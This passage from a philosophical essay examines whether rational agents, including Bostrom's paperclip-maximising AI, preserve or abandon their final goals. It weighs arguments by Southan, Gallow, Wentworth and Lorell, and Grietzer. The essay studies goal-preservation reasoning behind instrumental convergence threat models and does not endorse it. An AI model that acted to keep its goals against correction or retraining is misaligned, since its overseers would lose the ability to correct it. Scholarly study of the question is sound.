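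A critic in that discussion replies with a simplified version of another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She starts painting and does not press the button. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means. On this view, failing to take the means is enough to make someone means-irrational, so it does not matter that Marian will no longer have the goal when the wall is left unfinished.

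The reply seems to work for Marian, because she keeps her end while refusing the means, which the wide-scope requirement forbids. It doesn't seem to work for Ronya, because she gives up her end in the act of deciding, which the requirement allows.

Another commenter thinks the argument overlooks how agents evaluate the future. An agent could judge each future day by the goal it has now, or by the goal it will have on that day. Suppose it can make ten paperclips a day for two days, or change its goal overnight.

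| Plan | First day | Second day | Score by its present goal | Score by each day's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Switch to chalk marks | 10 paperclips | 50 chalk marks | 10 | 60 |

An agent that scores its future by its present goal will keep that goal. If it instead scores each day by the goal it has that day, it has no reason to prefer paperclips to cakes, and would do best to adopt a very easy goal immediately. Southan replies that the argument assumes neither method, because it is not about how to get the highest score. But Bostrom's agent surely uses the first method, since it wants paperclips to exist, rather than wanting to get whatever it happens to want.

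A further objection is that a goal without any desire behind it is hardly a goal. If I tell my boss that my goal is to finish a report I have no desire to finish, I am more or less lying. Southan accepts that the disagreement may well be about what it is to have a goal. On the Humean account of pro-attitudes, someone who wants a blue wall is disposed to stay committed to that goal, so far as she thinks her commitment will help to produce one. Most people have other desires that can outweigh this disposition, but an agent with a single end has no such desires.

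Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to argue that means-end rationality does favour choices that preserve an agent's desires. Ronya may still have done nothing irrational, because a tendency to keep one's goals is weaker than a requirement to keep them. But even if so, Southan and his co-authors have not given her a reason to stop wanting cake. An agent that dropped its only end in this way would have lost it rather than revised it in the sense of question (c).

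### Doing without a final goal

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, question whether an agent needs a fixed ultimate end, or *terminal* goal, and ask whether its highest goals could instead be the same kind of thing as its sub-goals. They illustrate how sub-goals fit together with a restaurant cook who has to bake a cake for a customer. If the cake were all she cared about, she might as well ruin the oven in baking it. Because the cake is one sub-goal among many, she leaves the oven in working order and doesn't use up all the eggs. She can do this without knowing what anyone else in the kitchen ultimately wants, because almost everyone there will need an oven.

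One objection is that a sub-goal gets its limits from the goal it serves. The cook spares the oven because other people's dinners depend on it. If her highest goal served nothing further, it would by definition be an ultimate end, however considerately she pursued it. Wentworth and Lorell could say that she should act *as if* her goal served some larger purpose she does not know. But then she still seems to have an ultimate end, which is to be useful, or at least not to get in the way, whatever others turn out to want. This end would make her sub-goals very flexible, but it does not explain what could lead her to revise the end itself.

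In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), the philosopher Peli Grietzer argues that much of what people value does not divide neatly into means and ends. Mathematics and friendship are *practices*, in which acting well now tends to make it possible to act well later. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. A mathematician who tries to do such work does not first decide which theorems are valuable in themselves and then choose others as means to them.

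One worry is that this counts the same value twice. Suppose one theorem is worth 5 in itself and leads to another worth 5. If we also give the first theorem 5 for leading to the second, the total is 15, although the two are worth only 10. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* makes this point about adding up instrumental values. Grietzer instead treats the fact that good theorems lead to others as evidence that mathematicians are right to care about good theorems, not as extra value to add. People similarly defend quantum physics by citing the technology it has made possible, without meaning that the physics is worth only as much as the technology.

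This is a form of mutual support, and its familiar weakness is that bad practices can have it too. In a gang of swindlers, for example, every skilful fraud could train apprentices who go on to commit better ones.

A more direct objection is that a distinction can exist even if people fail to draw it. Suppose a dying mathematician finds an elegant proof that she knows nobody will ever read. If the proof is still worth finding, it has some value apart from what it leads to. Grietzer concedes that one might be able to separate Tao's account into a measure of mathematical value and a theory about what produces it, but calls this "artificial and misleading". It may well be a poor description of how mathematicians think, but someone could build an agent that did think this way, choosing theorems to raise the total on a fixed measure of value. Grietzer allows that such agents may be just as natural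 as people who pursue practices.
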